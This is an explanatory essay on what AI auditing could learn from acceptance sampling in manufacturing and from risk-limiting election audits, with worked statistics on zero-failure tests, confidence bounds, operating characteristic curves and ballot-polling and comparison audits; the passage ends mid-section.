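# What AI Auditing Could Borrow from Risk-Limiting Election Audits and Acceptance Sampling

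## What a sampling check promises, and what an AI audit is

In a sampling check, an inspector examines a random part of something large and draws a conclusion about all of it. Factories check deliveries of parts this way and election offices check vote counts, and both decide in advance how often they are willing to be wrong. AI auditing, which means examining AI systems against criteria set beforehand, is much newer, and auditors rarely state the chance that their results are wrong.

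The population is everything the conclusion is meant to cover: all the bolts in a delivery, all the ballots cast in a county, or all uses of an AI system in a stated setting, such as every question that patients will ask a hospital's chatbot this year. A trial is one unit of testing that the inspector counts once. The failure rate is the share of trials that the audit counts as failures. Knowing the true rate for the whole population would require examining all of it, which is impossible when it includes questions that patients have yet to ask.

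The inspector takes a random sample, in which members of the population are selected by chance and each has a known, nonzero probability of selection. A large sample can still mislead if it isn't random. Before the 1936 US presidential election, the magazine Literary Digest polled people whose names it had taken from magazine subscription lists and telephone directories. More than two million responded, and the magazine predicted a Republican win, which was badly wrong.

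Even a properly random sample can mislead. A good system may happen to fail during the test and be rejected, or a bad system may happen to behave well and be accepted. When an auditor passes an AI system whose true failure rate is above the stated limit, that is a false certification. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, compared the choice between the two errors to a court's choice between convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one. They wrote that which error is worse depends on the punishment, the danger to the community and current ethical views, and that mathematics can only show how to control and minimize the two risks, so people have to decide how to balance them.

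### The zero-failure rule

The simplest sampling check has a harsh pass mark: the auditor runs n trials and passes the system only if none of them fails. Call the true failure rate p. A single trial then goes well with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chances in another, the probabilities multiply, and all n trials go well with probability

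(1 − p)^n

A system that fails 1% of the time has a 90% chance of showing no failures in 10 trials, a 37% chance in 100 and a just under 5% chance in 299. A system that fails more often has a smaller chance, so the calculation is needed only at the 1% limit.

Now suppose the auditor wants to pass a system with failure rate p no more often than some small error level a. The requirement is (1 − p)^n ≤ a. Taking logarithms turns it into n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(a), and since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it flips the inequality:

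n ≥ ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.01 and a = 0.05, the two logarithms are about −0.01005 and −2.996, and their ratio is 298.07. The auditor can only run whole trials, so 299 are needed. After 298 clean trials the chance is still 5.004%, just above the 5% limit. The usual way to state the result is that 299 clean trials exclude a failure rate of 1% at 95% confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, arrives at the same number for red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI model misbehave.

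For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the required number of trials is about 3/p. Conversely, n trials without a failure exclude failure rates above roughly 3/n. Doctors know this as the rule of three, from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to keep the rule in mind whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. Keyhole surgery was booming, and none of the series of gallbladder and appendix operations that Eypasch and colleagues collected reported a major injury to a blood vessel that cost a patient a limb or their life. Applying the rule, they found that these records were compatible with true rates as high as 4 in 1,000 in the best case and 12 in 100 in the worst.

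Such a calculation gives an upper confidence bound, a number computed from the sample by a method that has only a small, stated chance of producing a result below the true failure rate. If n trials produce no failures, the exact bound is 1 − a^(1/n), where a is that stated chance. For 299 trials and a 5% chance, the bound is 0.997%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use the formula to plan experiments. Their example is cisplatin, a cancer drug that irreversibly damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If every treated patient keeps their hearing, researchers need seven patients to say with 90% confidence that a protective treatment does better than 31%. When the sample contains failures, the bound is the failure rate at which that few failures would have only a 5% chance of occurring. One failure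 in 299 trials raises the bound from about 1% to about 1.6%.

The rule requires little testing by the auditor, but it can deny a developer a certificate even when the system is well within the limit. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses, a tenth of the 1% limit, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials and being rejected. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the chance of rejection is 78%. Sampling plans that tolerate a few failures in a larger sample reduce this problem, and manufacturers have long used them.

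### What the 95% refers to

An auditor who certifies a failure rate "below 1% with 95% confidence" has not shown that there is a 95% chance that the system fails less than 1% of the time, although most people who read the certificate will conclude that.

Neyman and Pearson did not think that a test based on probability could, by itself, give valuable evidence about whether one particular hypothesis is true. They looked instead for a rule of behaviour which ensures that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong." The 95% in a 95% confidence interval is a property of such a rule. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, explains that any one interval either contains the true value or doesn't, and that the percentage describes how often intervals from very many studies would contain it if every assumption behind them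 were correct.

The two readings can differ widely. Suppose 1,000 developers each submit a system that fails slightly more than 1% of the time. Nearly 50 of those systems will get through 299 trials without a failure, and all of their certificates will be false. If another 1,000 developers submit systems that never fail, all of them will get certificates, and all the certificates will be true. The auditor runs the same trials in both cases and writes the same 95% on every certificate. The 5% error level limits the share of bad systems that get through, but not the share of certificates that are wrong, which also depends on how many bad systems people submit.

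*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* traces the mistake to confusing what is known before the data come in, when the method has a fixed chance of success, with what is known afterwards. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found such misunderstandings in every group that researchers had studied, including experienced and highly educated people.

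An auditor can compute the probability that readers want only by adding a prior, a statement of how likely the various failure rates were before any testing. After a test with no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) works through the case of a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. With a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, the true rate has a 95% chance of being below almost the same figure. With a prior built around the old agent's record, the same patient data give a limit of 0.11%, lower by a factor of sixteen.

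Winkler and colleagues take this as an argument for priors, and they have a point. An upper bound is a cautious figure, not a best guess, and using it in further calculations can mislead people, even making a danger look smaller. The newborn daughter of one of the three researchers was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-alarm rate put her chance of having the disorder below 2%. Using a best estimate that drew on expert knowledge put it at about 5%.

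The need for a prior is a serious drawback, though, for a certificate that strangers are supposed to rely on. A developer and a regulator will seldom start from the same beliefs about the developer's product, and whoever picks the prior largely picks the result. Even so, they can agree that a procedure passes bad systems at most 5% of the time. As a compromise, Kaur proposes reporting how strongly a result should shift belief between two named failure rates and letting readers supply their own prior. By that formula, 299 trials without a failure favour a rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1% by about 4.5 to 1, which is real evidence but weaker than "95%" suggests to most people.

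### What an AI audit is

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines AI auditing as the systematic evaluation of an AI system, its development and its behaviour against criteria set in advance. The criteria may come from a law, an industry standard or the developer's own claims. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools for bias. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter definition for the most capable systems, under which outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify a company's safety claims and also evaluate its systems and practices. It says that no audit met this standard by the end of 2025, though a few reviews came close. Cen and Alur's broader definition is enough for questions about failure rates.

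Three kinds of people do the work. The developer's own staff audit systems to improve them and to check that they comply with regulations, but according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), outside stakeholders and the public do not regard such internal audits as credible or independent. A developer can also hire an outsider, under a contract that settles what the outsider may look at. Here money is the obvious worry, and Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. And there are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough experts, or move fast enough, to do most of the auditing themselves,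 and would rather have private auditors under public supervision. (The vocabulary isn't settled. Cen and Alur use "third-party" only for auditors whom the audited organisation has not hired, while other writers apply it to any independent outsider.)

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access to models, meaning that they could send inputs and read outputs, as an ordinary user can. This is less of a handicap for counting failures than it sounds. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should get, partly because the behaviour it reveals undoubtedly belongs to the system. But a failure rate can be only one part of an audit, because black-box access can't show whether the developer follows good practice. Brundage and colleagues also warn that testing a model in isolation misses risks that come from the company around it, such as a dangerous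 model that staff use only internally.

Cen and Alur also suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption and whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof. Under the zero-failure rule, the presumption is that the system fails too often, and the developer has to overturn it with enough trials without a failure.

Most AI testing doesn't quite do this. A developer or evaluator typically runs a model on a test set, a fixed list of prompts or tasks, and reports the score. If the model passes all 299 items, that result describes only those items. To conclude that the model fails less than 1% of the time in the population the items are supposed to represent, the tester must have drawn them at random from that population, or must give a reason why they behave like a random sample. But people usually write or pick test items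 because they seem hard, important, or typical of an attack. Kaur points out that without an assumption linking the test to real use, a clean result places no upper limit on the failure rate in real use. For example, a chatbot that gives dangerous advice only in Welsh would pass any English test set, however long. Adding more English items would lower the bound the formula gives, but that bound would not apply to conversations in Welsh.

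Manufacturing and elections are the places to look for a better arrangement, because stated error rates already have legal standing there. A purchase contract can name a sampling plan, under which the buyer accepts or rejects a whole delivery based on the items sampled. Election law in several US states includes audits with a risk limit, which is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a reported outcome if that outcome is wrong. Inspectors and election officials know what they are sampling from and can physically draw from it, and the contract or the law settles what happens when the sample looks bad. How many of these conditions can an AI audit meet? What would regulators, courts and the public need before they could rely on a certificate that an AI system fails no more often than a stated rate?

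## How acceptance sampling decides on a lot of goods

During the Second World War, the US military had to decide which deliveries of bullets were fit for use. Testing a bullet uses it up, so the military couldn't test them all and still have any to ship, but shipping them untested could have been disastrous in battle. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the online statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), introduces the method with this case. Buyers also use sampling when checking every item would cost too much or take too long.

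The buyer and the supplier first agree on what makes up a lot, the batch that the buyer will accept or reject as a whole. They also agree on the sample size n and the acceptance number c, the most failures the sample can contain for the lot to pass. An inspector then draws n items at random from the lot, tests each one and counts the failures. If there are at most c, the buyer accepts the whole lot, including the untested items. Otherwise, the buyer rejects it. Statisticians write such a sampling plan as (n, c), so the zero-failure rule with 299 trials is (299, 0).

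As NIST points out, the main purpose of acceptance sampling is to decide whether to accept the lot rather than to estimate its quality, and a sample big enough for a sensible decision may give only a rough estimate.

### The chance that a lot passes

Suppose that a share p of the items are bad and that the lot is far larger than the sample. The chance of drawing d bad items and n − d good ones in one particular order is p^d × (1 − p)^(n − d). The bad items can turn up in any order, so this has to be multiplied by C(n, d), the number of ways to choose d positions out of n. The lot passes with 0, 1, 2 or any other number of failures up to c, and adding up those cases gives the binomial formula:

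P(accept) = sum over d = 0, …, c of C(n, d) × p^d × (1 − p)^(n − d)

*Hypothesis-based acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (Klauenberg, Müller and Elster, 2021) uses the plan (86, 2) as an example. This plan passes a lot if a sample of 86 items contains at most two bad ones. If 1% of the lot is bad, the sample contains no bad items 42.1% of the time, one 36.6% of the time and two 15.7% of the time, so the lot passes 94.4% of the time. The paper reports more than 95%, but its own formula gives this lower figure. If 7% of the lot is bad, the three chances are 0.2%, 1.3% and 4.0%, and the lot passes only 5.5% of the time.

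The binomial formula assumes that the chance of drawing a bad item stays the same from one draw to the next. In a small lot it doesn't, because every good item the inspector takes out raises the share of bad ones among the rest. When the sample is a sizeable part of the lot, the inspector needs the hypergeometric formula. For a lot of N items of which D are bad, the chance of exactly d bad items in the sample is

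C(D, d) × C(N − D, n − d) / C(N, n)

The difference can be large. Suppose a lot of 100 items has seven bad ones, and an inspector samples 86 and leaves out 14. The lot passes only if at least five of the seven bad items are among those 14. The chance of that is about 1 in 2,100, but the binomial formula gives 1 in 18.

### The operating characteristic curve

Repeating the calculation for every possible share of bad items gives the operating characteristic curve, a graph of the chance of passing against the true quality of the lot. For the plan (86, 2), some of its points are:

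| Bad items in the lot | Chance that the lot passes |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.1% |
| 1% | 94.4% |
| 2% | 75.3% |
| 3% | 52.1% |
| 5% | 19.0% |
| 7% | 5.5% |

An ideal curve would stay at 100% up to the agreed limit and then drop straight to zero, but only checking every item can achieve that. With any sample, the curve slopes down more gradually, and a larger sample makes it steeper.

The producer's risk is the chance that the buyer rejects a good lot, and the consumer's risk is the chance that the buyer accepts a bad one. Calculating these risks requires defining good and bad lots. The acceptance quality limit, or AQL, is the share of bad items at which a lot should nearly always pass, and the limiting quality is the share at which it should hardly ever pass. If the parties set these at 1% and 7%, the plan (86, 2) has a producer's risk of 5.6% and a consumer's risk of 5.5%. The textbook chapter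 *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives standard values of 5% for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's risk, while NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* reports typical values from 1% to 20%.

Under this plan, a lot with 3% bad items passes more often than not, even though the acceptance quality limit (AQL) is 1%. The name is easy to misread, and a buyer may well think it means that accepted lots have at most 1% bad items. The AQL mostly protects the supplier, while the limiting quality protects the buyer. A certificate that an AI system fails no more often than a stated rate would therefore have to use that rate as the limiting quality.

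Both risks describe the plan rather than any particular lot, just as the 95% on a certificate describes the auditor's procedure. Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024) call such risks "operationally useless" during an inspection because they depend on the true share of bad items, which the inspector doesn't know. The risks are useful for designing the plan beforehand, when a buyer and a supplier usually have firm ideas about which quality levels matter to them.

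### How two points fix a plan

To design a plan, the parties choose two points on the curve and look for the smallest sample that satisfies both. For example, they might require that a lot with 1% bad items pass at least 95% of the time and one with 7% pass at most 5% of the time. European law sets the same two points for measuring instruments such as gas meters. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* notes that the two equations have no simple direct solution, so in practice a computer searches for the answer.

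The search is simple enough to follow by hand. It starts with no allowed failures and finds the smallest sample with which a lot with a 7% failure rate passes at most 5% of the time. The next step is to check how often a lot with a 1% failure rate passes. If it passes too rarely, the search allows one more failure and repeats both steps.

| Failures allowed | Sample needed | Chance that a lot with 1% bad items passes |
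|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 65.6% |
| 1 | 66 | 85.9% |
| 2 | 88 | 94.1% |
| 3 | 109 | 97.6% |

Only the plan in the last row, (109, 3), meets both demands, and Klauenberg and colleagues find that it is the smallest plan for a very large lot. The plan (86, 2) narrowly fails both. For a lot of just 258 instruments, they use the hypergeometric formula and need only 57 items, with one allowed failure.

The top row is the zero-failure rule again, and it rejects more than a third of the lots that both parties regard as good. A supplier who wants a 95% chance of passing must keep bad items down to about 0.12%, about a tenth of the 1.26% that is enough under (109, 3). At 7% bad items, the two plans protect the buyer almost equally. The zero-failure plan rejects more of the lots in between. A lot with 3% bad items passes 28% of the time, compared with 59% under (109, 3). A buyer who wants to keep such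 lots out has a reason to use the zero-failure plan, but could also say so openly and agree with the supplier on a lower limiting quality.

Most of the inspection work comes from setting the AQL and the limiting quality close together. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the example of a lot of 500 items with an AQL of 5% and a consumer's risk of about 20%. A sample of 51 is enough if the limiting quality is 15%, but if the buyer lowers it to 8%, the inspector has to test 226 items, nearly half the lot.

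### Second samples and tightened inspection

An inspector can often save work with a double sampling plan, which starts with a smaller sample and adds a second only if the first result is unclear. In an example from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a single sampling plan for a lot of 1,000 items tests 134 and allows three failures. The double plan tests 88 items first, and the lot passes if at most one fails and is rejected if four or more fail. If two or three fail, the inspector tests another 88 and accepts the lot if the total number of failures is at most four. Under both plans, the consumer's risk, or the chance of accepting a bad lot, is 7.8% when 5% of the items are bad. The double plan is slightly less likely to reject a good lot. It can require up to 176 tests, but the average is about 106 for a lot with 1% bad items.

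In a sequential plan, the inspector tests one item at a time and decides after each one whether to accept the lot, reject it or continue. This makes the daily workload unpredictable and requires more bookkeeping. If a laboratory needs two or three days for each result, as with tests for microbes in food, even a double plan may be impractical.

When a supplier delivers a series of lots, the buyer can also use the results from earlier ones. Standard schemes switch to a tighter plan after rejections and return to the normal one after a run of accepted lots. *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains a very simple scheme with samples of 20, in which normal inspection allows one failure and tightened inspection allows none. The inspector switches to tightened inspection after any rejected lot and back to normal after any accepted one.

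| | Lots with 2% bad items that pass | Lots with 8% bad items that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normal plan only | 94% | 52% |
| Tightened plan only | 67% | 19% |
| Switching between them | 92% | 28% |

With the same 20 tests per lot, switching between the normal and tightened plans keeps nearly all of the normal plan's fairness to good suppliers and most of the tightened plan's protection. This is because a supplier who keeps sending lots with 8% bad items is under tightened inspection 72% of the time, compared with 8% of the time for one whose lots have 2% bad items. These are long-run figures for suppliers whose quality stays steady. If a good supplier sends a single lot with 8% bad items, it will most likely be inspected under the normal plan, which passes such lots about half the time.

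### What happens to a rejected lot

In the simplest case the buyer sends the lot back. Returns are expensive for the supplier, which gives even a small buyer some influence over quality. But the buyer has to make sure the same lot doesn't come back unchanged. A lot with 7% bad items has a 5.5% chance of passing under (86, 2) each time it is freshly sampled, and if the supplier submits it ten times, it has a 43% chance of passing at least once.

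The other common arrangement is to screen the rejected lot, which means testing every remaining item and replacing the bad ones. Screening limits the average share of bad items in everything that leaves inspection. NIST gives an example with lots of 10,000 and the plan (52, 3). If 3% of incoming items are bad, the outgoing average is 2.8%, since most lots pass without screening. If 12% are bad, the outgoing average is only 1.4%, because inspectors reject and screen nearly every lot. The worst outgoing average, about 3.7%, occurs when roughly 6% of incoming items are bad. The long-run average therefore stays below about 4% whatever the supplier's quality, as long as that quality is steady, though a single accepted lot can be worse. The average number of tests per lot rises from 753 when 3% of incoming items are bad to 8,854 when 12% are. Screening works only where testing leaves the item usable,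 so it would not have helped with bullets.

### Deming's objection

The best-known critic of acceptance sampling is W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese manufacturers after World War II. The third point in the Deming Institute's *Deming’s 14 Points for Management* begins, "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality." An inspector can remove bad items, but someone has to change the production process to make the next ones better.

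Deming, in *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975), distinguishes two kinds of study that call for different reasoning. An enumerative study estimates how many items in an existing stock belong to some class, for example to set a fair price for an inventory. An analytic study provides a basis for acting on the process that produces the items, to improve future output. Acceptance sampling answers an enumerative question about goods that have already been produced.

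A further, mathematical objection is that a sample doesn't help predict the quality of the untested items when the process is stable, meaning that every item has the same chance of being bad, independently of the others. Suppose that chance is 2% and an inspector tests 86 items from a lot of 1,000. Whether the sample contains no bad items or five, the best forecast is still that 2% of the other 914 are bad. Under (86, 2) the buyer rejects about a quarter of these lots, even though their untested items are no worse on average than those in the lots the buyer keeps.

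SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes Deming's rule, from *Out of the Crisis*, that under certain conditions the cheapest policy is to inspect either everything or nothing. For example, a test might cost $1, and a bad part might cause $50 of damage if it gets into a machine. If 1% of the parts are bad, each test prevents 50 cents of damage on average and isn't worth its price. If 5% are bad, each test prevents $2.50 of damage on average, so the buyer should test every part. Because all the parts carry the same risk, the buyer has no reason to test some and not others.

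This is correct, but it assumes the buyer knows that the process is stable and roughly how many bad items it makes. Many buyers know neither. In the early 1980s Ford bought so much from its suppliers that it could demand proof that their processes were under statistical control. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, smaller companies may lack that power, and their parts may come from suppliers and subcontractors on several continents. Such buyers can still check the goods that arrive.

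Sampling is also far more useful when lots differ. Suppose half of a supplier's lots have 1% bad items and half have 7%, and the buyer can't tell which are which. Under (86, 2) the buyer accepts about half of the lots, nearly all of them from the better group, so the accepted goods average 1.3% bad items, compared with 4% for all incoming goods. Hald (1978), in *Generalization of the Classical Attribute Sampling Inspection Plans*, similarly explains the classical plans' risk limits as protection against outliers, the occasional lots that are much worse than the rest.

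Deming did not reject acceptance sampling outright. His *Statistical Control of Quality in Japan* (1969) lists it, "where appropriate", among the uses of statistics. Still, industry has largely moved towards his view. Göb and colleagues report that routine mass sampling of finished products has been disappearing for decades, though it survives in pharmaceuticals, medical devices and food, where regulators require it. In a standard adapted from a military one, the standards organisation ASTM (2016) encourages producers to offer effective process control in place of the prescribed sampling. That seems sensible, because buyers need less sampling when they can see convincing evidence about the process. Without that evidence, they have little besides sampling to rely on.

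### A lot mixed from two processes

A critic in Quality Digest, a trade magazine, objected that acceptance sampling requires two contradictory beliefs, that each lot is uniform and that successive lots are completely different. Lots do have to differ for sampling to sort them, but they don't have to differ completely. The items within a lot don't have to be uniform either, as long as the sample is really random.

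A lot of 10,000 items might be packed in 100 boxes of 100. Ninety boxes come from a production line that makes no bad items. The other ten come from a faulty line, and 70% of their items are bad, so 7% of the whole lot is bad. If the inspector picks 86 items at random from all 10,000, the lot passes about 5.5% of the time. This is the same rate as if the bad items were spread evenly, because the formula uses only the overall share of bad items.

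Drawing items from across 100 boxes is tedious, so an inspector might instead open one box at random and take all 86 items from it. There is a 90% chance that the box comes from the good line, in which case the lot passes. Each item still has the same chance of selection, but the draws are no longer independent, because items from the same box are good or bad together. This raises the consumer's risk from 5.5% to 90%.

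Even a perfect random sample can pass a lot whose bad items are concentrated in a few boxes. Suppose now that the faulty line makes only 10% bad items, so that the lot as a whole has 1%. The lot passes 94.4% of the time, as it should under the agreed standard, but a customer who receives one of the faulty line's ten boxes gets about ten bad items in a hundred. This gives a supplier with a poor batch a reason to mix it with good stock. The remedy is to treat each line's output as a separate lot. Under (86, 2), the faulty line's goods would then pass less than 1% of the time.

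This is why *Attribute Sampling Plans* quotes a definition of a lot as a quantity accumulated under conditions "considered uniform for sampling purposes". A buyer of manufactured goods can require such uniformity in the contract and check the production line number on the box. It is much less clear what a uniform lot would be for an AI model.

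## How a risk-limiting audit checks an election result

An election audit has a clearly defined population, the ballots cast in a contest. Their number is fixed, and if voters used paper, a person can take any ballot out of storage and read it. The auditor's question is also narrower than the one about a delivery of parts. Machines misread a few ballots in almost any large election, so the auditor asks only whether they misread enough to change who won.

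Many US states have long required officials to recount a fixed share of precincts by hand, such as 1% in California. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (Hall, Miratrix and colleagues, 2009) explains that the statistical methods of the time aimed for a good chance of finding at least one error if the outcome was wrong. But hand counts of paper ballots nearly always turn up some discrepancy, and most of the laws had no rule for what to do after finding one.

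Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, published the first risk-limiting method in 2008. Auditors start by assuming that the reported outcome is wrong. They draw ballots at random and read them until the evidence against that assumption is strong enough to reject it. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand, and that result replaces the reported one. The risk limit is the maximum chance that they stop before a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong.

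Because of this fallback, an election audit has nothing like the producer's risk. When the reported result is correct, an unlucky sample of ballots only makes more work for the auditors, since only a full hand count can change the result. Officials can also stop sampling and count every ballot at any time, and *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) points out that this never raises the risk of leaving a wrong result in place.

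An audit can limit the risk using only its fallback, a full hand count. Hall and colleagues describe a deliberately crude audit in which officials draw lots to decide whether to count a contest completely by hand. This meets the definition without any statistics, but for a risk limit of 5%, officials would have to hand-count 95% of all contests, including the ones the machines got right. Sampling is meant to avoid most of that work when the reported outcome is correct.

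### BRAVO, one ballot at a time

The best-known method is *BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012), a ballot-polling audit, in which auditors read randomly drawn ballots and need nothing from the voting machines except the reported result. It is based on a sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, the same kind used in factory plans that test one item at a time.

Suppose the machines report that Alice beat Bob by 55% to 45%, and the risk limit is 5%. The auditors keep a running score, which starts at 1. They draw a ballot at random, read it and put it back. They multiply the score by 1.1 if the vote is for Alice and by 0.9 if it is for Bob, and they leave it unchanged if the ballot is blank or invalid. When the score reaches 20, they stop and confirm that Alice won.

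Each multiplier is a candidate's reported share divided by 50%, the share each candidate would have in a tie. The score is therefore how many times more probable the drawn ballots are if the reported shares are exactly right than if the contest was a tie. The stopping point of 20 is 1 divided by the risk limit.

Each ballot changes the score only slightly. Two votes for Alice and one for Bob bring it to 1.1 × 1.1 × 0.9 = 1.089. If the audit is still running after 600 ballots and they have split 330 for Alice to 270 for Bob, exactly as reported, the score is 20.2 and the audit ends. If they have split 300 to 300, the score is about 0.05, far too low to end the audit.

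### Why a wrong outcome seldom reaches 20

If the contest was really a tie, each ballot is equally likely to raise or lower the score by a tenth. The average multiplier is 1, so the average score stays at 1 however many ballots the auditors draw.

If 1,000 audits of tied contests each stop if their score reaches 20, their final scores add up to 1,000 on average. Because no score can be negative, the average total would exceed 1,000 if more than 50 audits reached 20 on average. So on average at most 50 audits, or 5%, can reach 20. *ALPHA* (Stark, 2022) gives the general version of this proof, which rests on an inequality that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939.

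A tie is the hardest case to catch. If Bob really won by 55% to 45%, the average multiplier is 0.99, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is less than 1 in 8,000.

The proof holds no matter when the auditors look at the score, so they can check it after every ballot for as long as they like, and the 5% limit still covers the whole audit. With an ordinary test designed for a fixed sample, each extra look would add to the chance of confirming a wrong result.

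### What the risk limit is not

In *Risk-Limiting Audits*, a Carter Center guide for election observers, Fryklund stresses that the risk limit is not the chance that the declared winner is the wrong one.

The share of confirmed winners who really lost depends on both the risk limit and how many outcomes were wrong before the audit, as with the error level behind a certificate. If the machines get one contest in 1,000 wrong, a 5% limit means that at most about one in 20,000 confirmed winners really lost.

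Bayesian audits do estimate the probability that the reported winner is wrong. Auditors start from a prior over possible election results, update it with each ballot, and stop when this "upset probability" is low enough (Blom, Stuckey and Teague 2019, *RAIRE*). Choosing the prior is as awkward here as it was for certificates. Morin, McClearn and colleagues have designed a polling audit that is both Bayesian and risk-limiting.

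### How many ballots it takes

When the report is right, the score grows because 55% of the ballots raise it. Growth by multiplication is easiest to follow in logarithms. A vote for Alice adds ln(1.1), about 0.0953, and a vote for Bob takes away about 0.1054, so the average gain per ballot is

0.55 × 0.0953 − 0.45 × 0.1054 ≈ 0.0050

The score starts at 1 and has to reach 20, so its natural logarithm has to rise from 0 to about 3.0. At 0.005 per ballot, that takes about 600 ballots on average. The formula that Blom and colleagues quote gives 608, because it includes a small correction for the last ballot usually carrying the score slightly past 20. Roughly half of such audits finish within 460 ballots, and about one in ten needs more than 1,200.

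This calculation does not depend on the size of the electorate. Fryklund repeats Stark's analogy that a cook who has stirred the soup well needs only a few spoonfuls to judge the salt, whatever the size of the pot. A sample of 608 ballots is a tiny fraction of the votes in a country with 100 million voters, but most of the votes in a village with 1,000, where officials might as well count them all.

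The sample size depends heavily on the margin. For a margin m, written as a fraction, the average gain per ballot is close to m²/2, so the sample grows with 1/m². At a margin of 1%, the average sample is about 60,000 ballots. Most large contests aren't that close. Lindeman and colleagues calculated the expected sample for 255 statewide presidential contests between 1992 and 2008, and the median was 307 ballots.

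BRAVO also works poorly when the machines overstate the winner's share, even if the race isn't close. If they report 55% for Alice but her real share is 52%, she still won, but the score tends to fall and the audit will probably end in a full hand count. With these multipliers, this happens whenever her real share is below about 52.5%. Stark's ALPHA avoids the problem by using the ballots already seen to update its estimate of her share before each draw. Since the auditors fix the multipliers before they see the next ballot, the average multiplier in a tie is still 1 and the proof still works. In some of Stark's examples, the sample is smaller by five orders of magnitude.

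In practice, officials fetch ballots in rounds of hundreds or thousands. According to *PROVIDENCE* (2022), BRAVO needs the fewest ballots on average when auditors draw them one at a time, but newer methods such as MINERVA need fewer than BRAVO when the rounds are large.

### Checking ballots against the machine's records

Many scanners produce a cast vote record for each ballot, a digital note of how the scanner read it. A polling audit does not use these records. In a comparison audit, auditors draw ballots at random and check each against its record. They must also check that the records add up to the reported result.

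Suppose again that Alice's reported margin is 10% of the ballots, but that she didn't really win. Errors in the records must then have inflated her margin by at least 10%. A single wrong record can inflate it by at most two votes, by recording a vote for Bob as a vote for Alice. So at least 5% of the records must be wrong, and the zero-failure rule applies again with a limit of 5%. If 59 randomly drawn ballots all match their records, the auditors can confirm the outcome. For a small margin m, the rule requires about 3 ÷ (m/2), or 6/m, ballots, so halving the margin doubles the sample.

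In a polling audit, halving the margin quadruples the required sample size. Even when the reported result is correct, nearly half the ballots are for the loser, and the auditors have to distinguish a true 55% for the winner from a true 50% despite random variation in the sample. That variation shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. A comparison audit of a well-counted election has very little noise because almost every ballot matches its recorded vote.

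Real comparison audits have to tolerate a few mismatches. Blom and colleagues describe a method of Stark's that does this but needs a slightly larger sample, about 66 ballots for Alice's 10% margin. If one of those ballots is a vote for Bob that the machine counted for Alice, the auditors need about 50 more. The table compares the two kinds of audit at a 5% risk limit, using the formulas in *RAIRE* and assuming the machines made no errors.

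| Reported margin | Ballot polling (BRAVO) | Ballot comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 153 | 33 |
| 10% | 608 | 66 |
| 5% | 2,415 | 132 |
| 2% | about 15,000 | 330 |
| 1% | about 60,000 | 659 |

*Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) cites a planning tool that gives a higher figure, about 1,200 ballots at a 1% margin. This is still a small fraction of the number needed for ballot polling.

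Comparison audits are less common than one would expect from these numbers, because auditors must be able to match a record to its ballot. When voters feed their own ballots into a scanner, the ballots drop into a bin in random order to protect the secrecy of the vote. Even if the scanner prints an identifier on each ballot, finding a particular one means looking through half the batch on average. Fuller and colleagues propose reversing the search by drawing any paper ballot, reading its identifier and looking up the record. However, several ballots might carry the same identifier. Some records would then have no matching ballot, and drawing ballots could not reveal them, so auditors also have to test for duplicates. For a contest in Connecticut with a 1% margin, this method needs 55% fewer ballots than polling.

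### More candidates and other voting systems

*Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2020) brought all these audits into one form, known as SHANGRLA. The auditors assign each ballot a 1 if it is a vote for Alice, a 0 if it is a vote for Bob, and ½ if it is anything else. Alice beat Bob exactly when the average over all ballots is above ½. For example, with 500 votes for Alice, 450 for Bob and 50 blank ballots, the average is 0.525.

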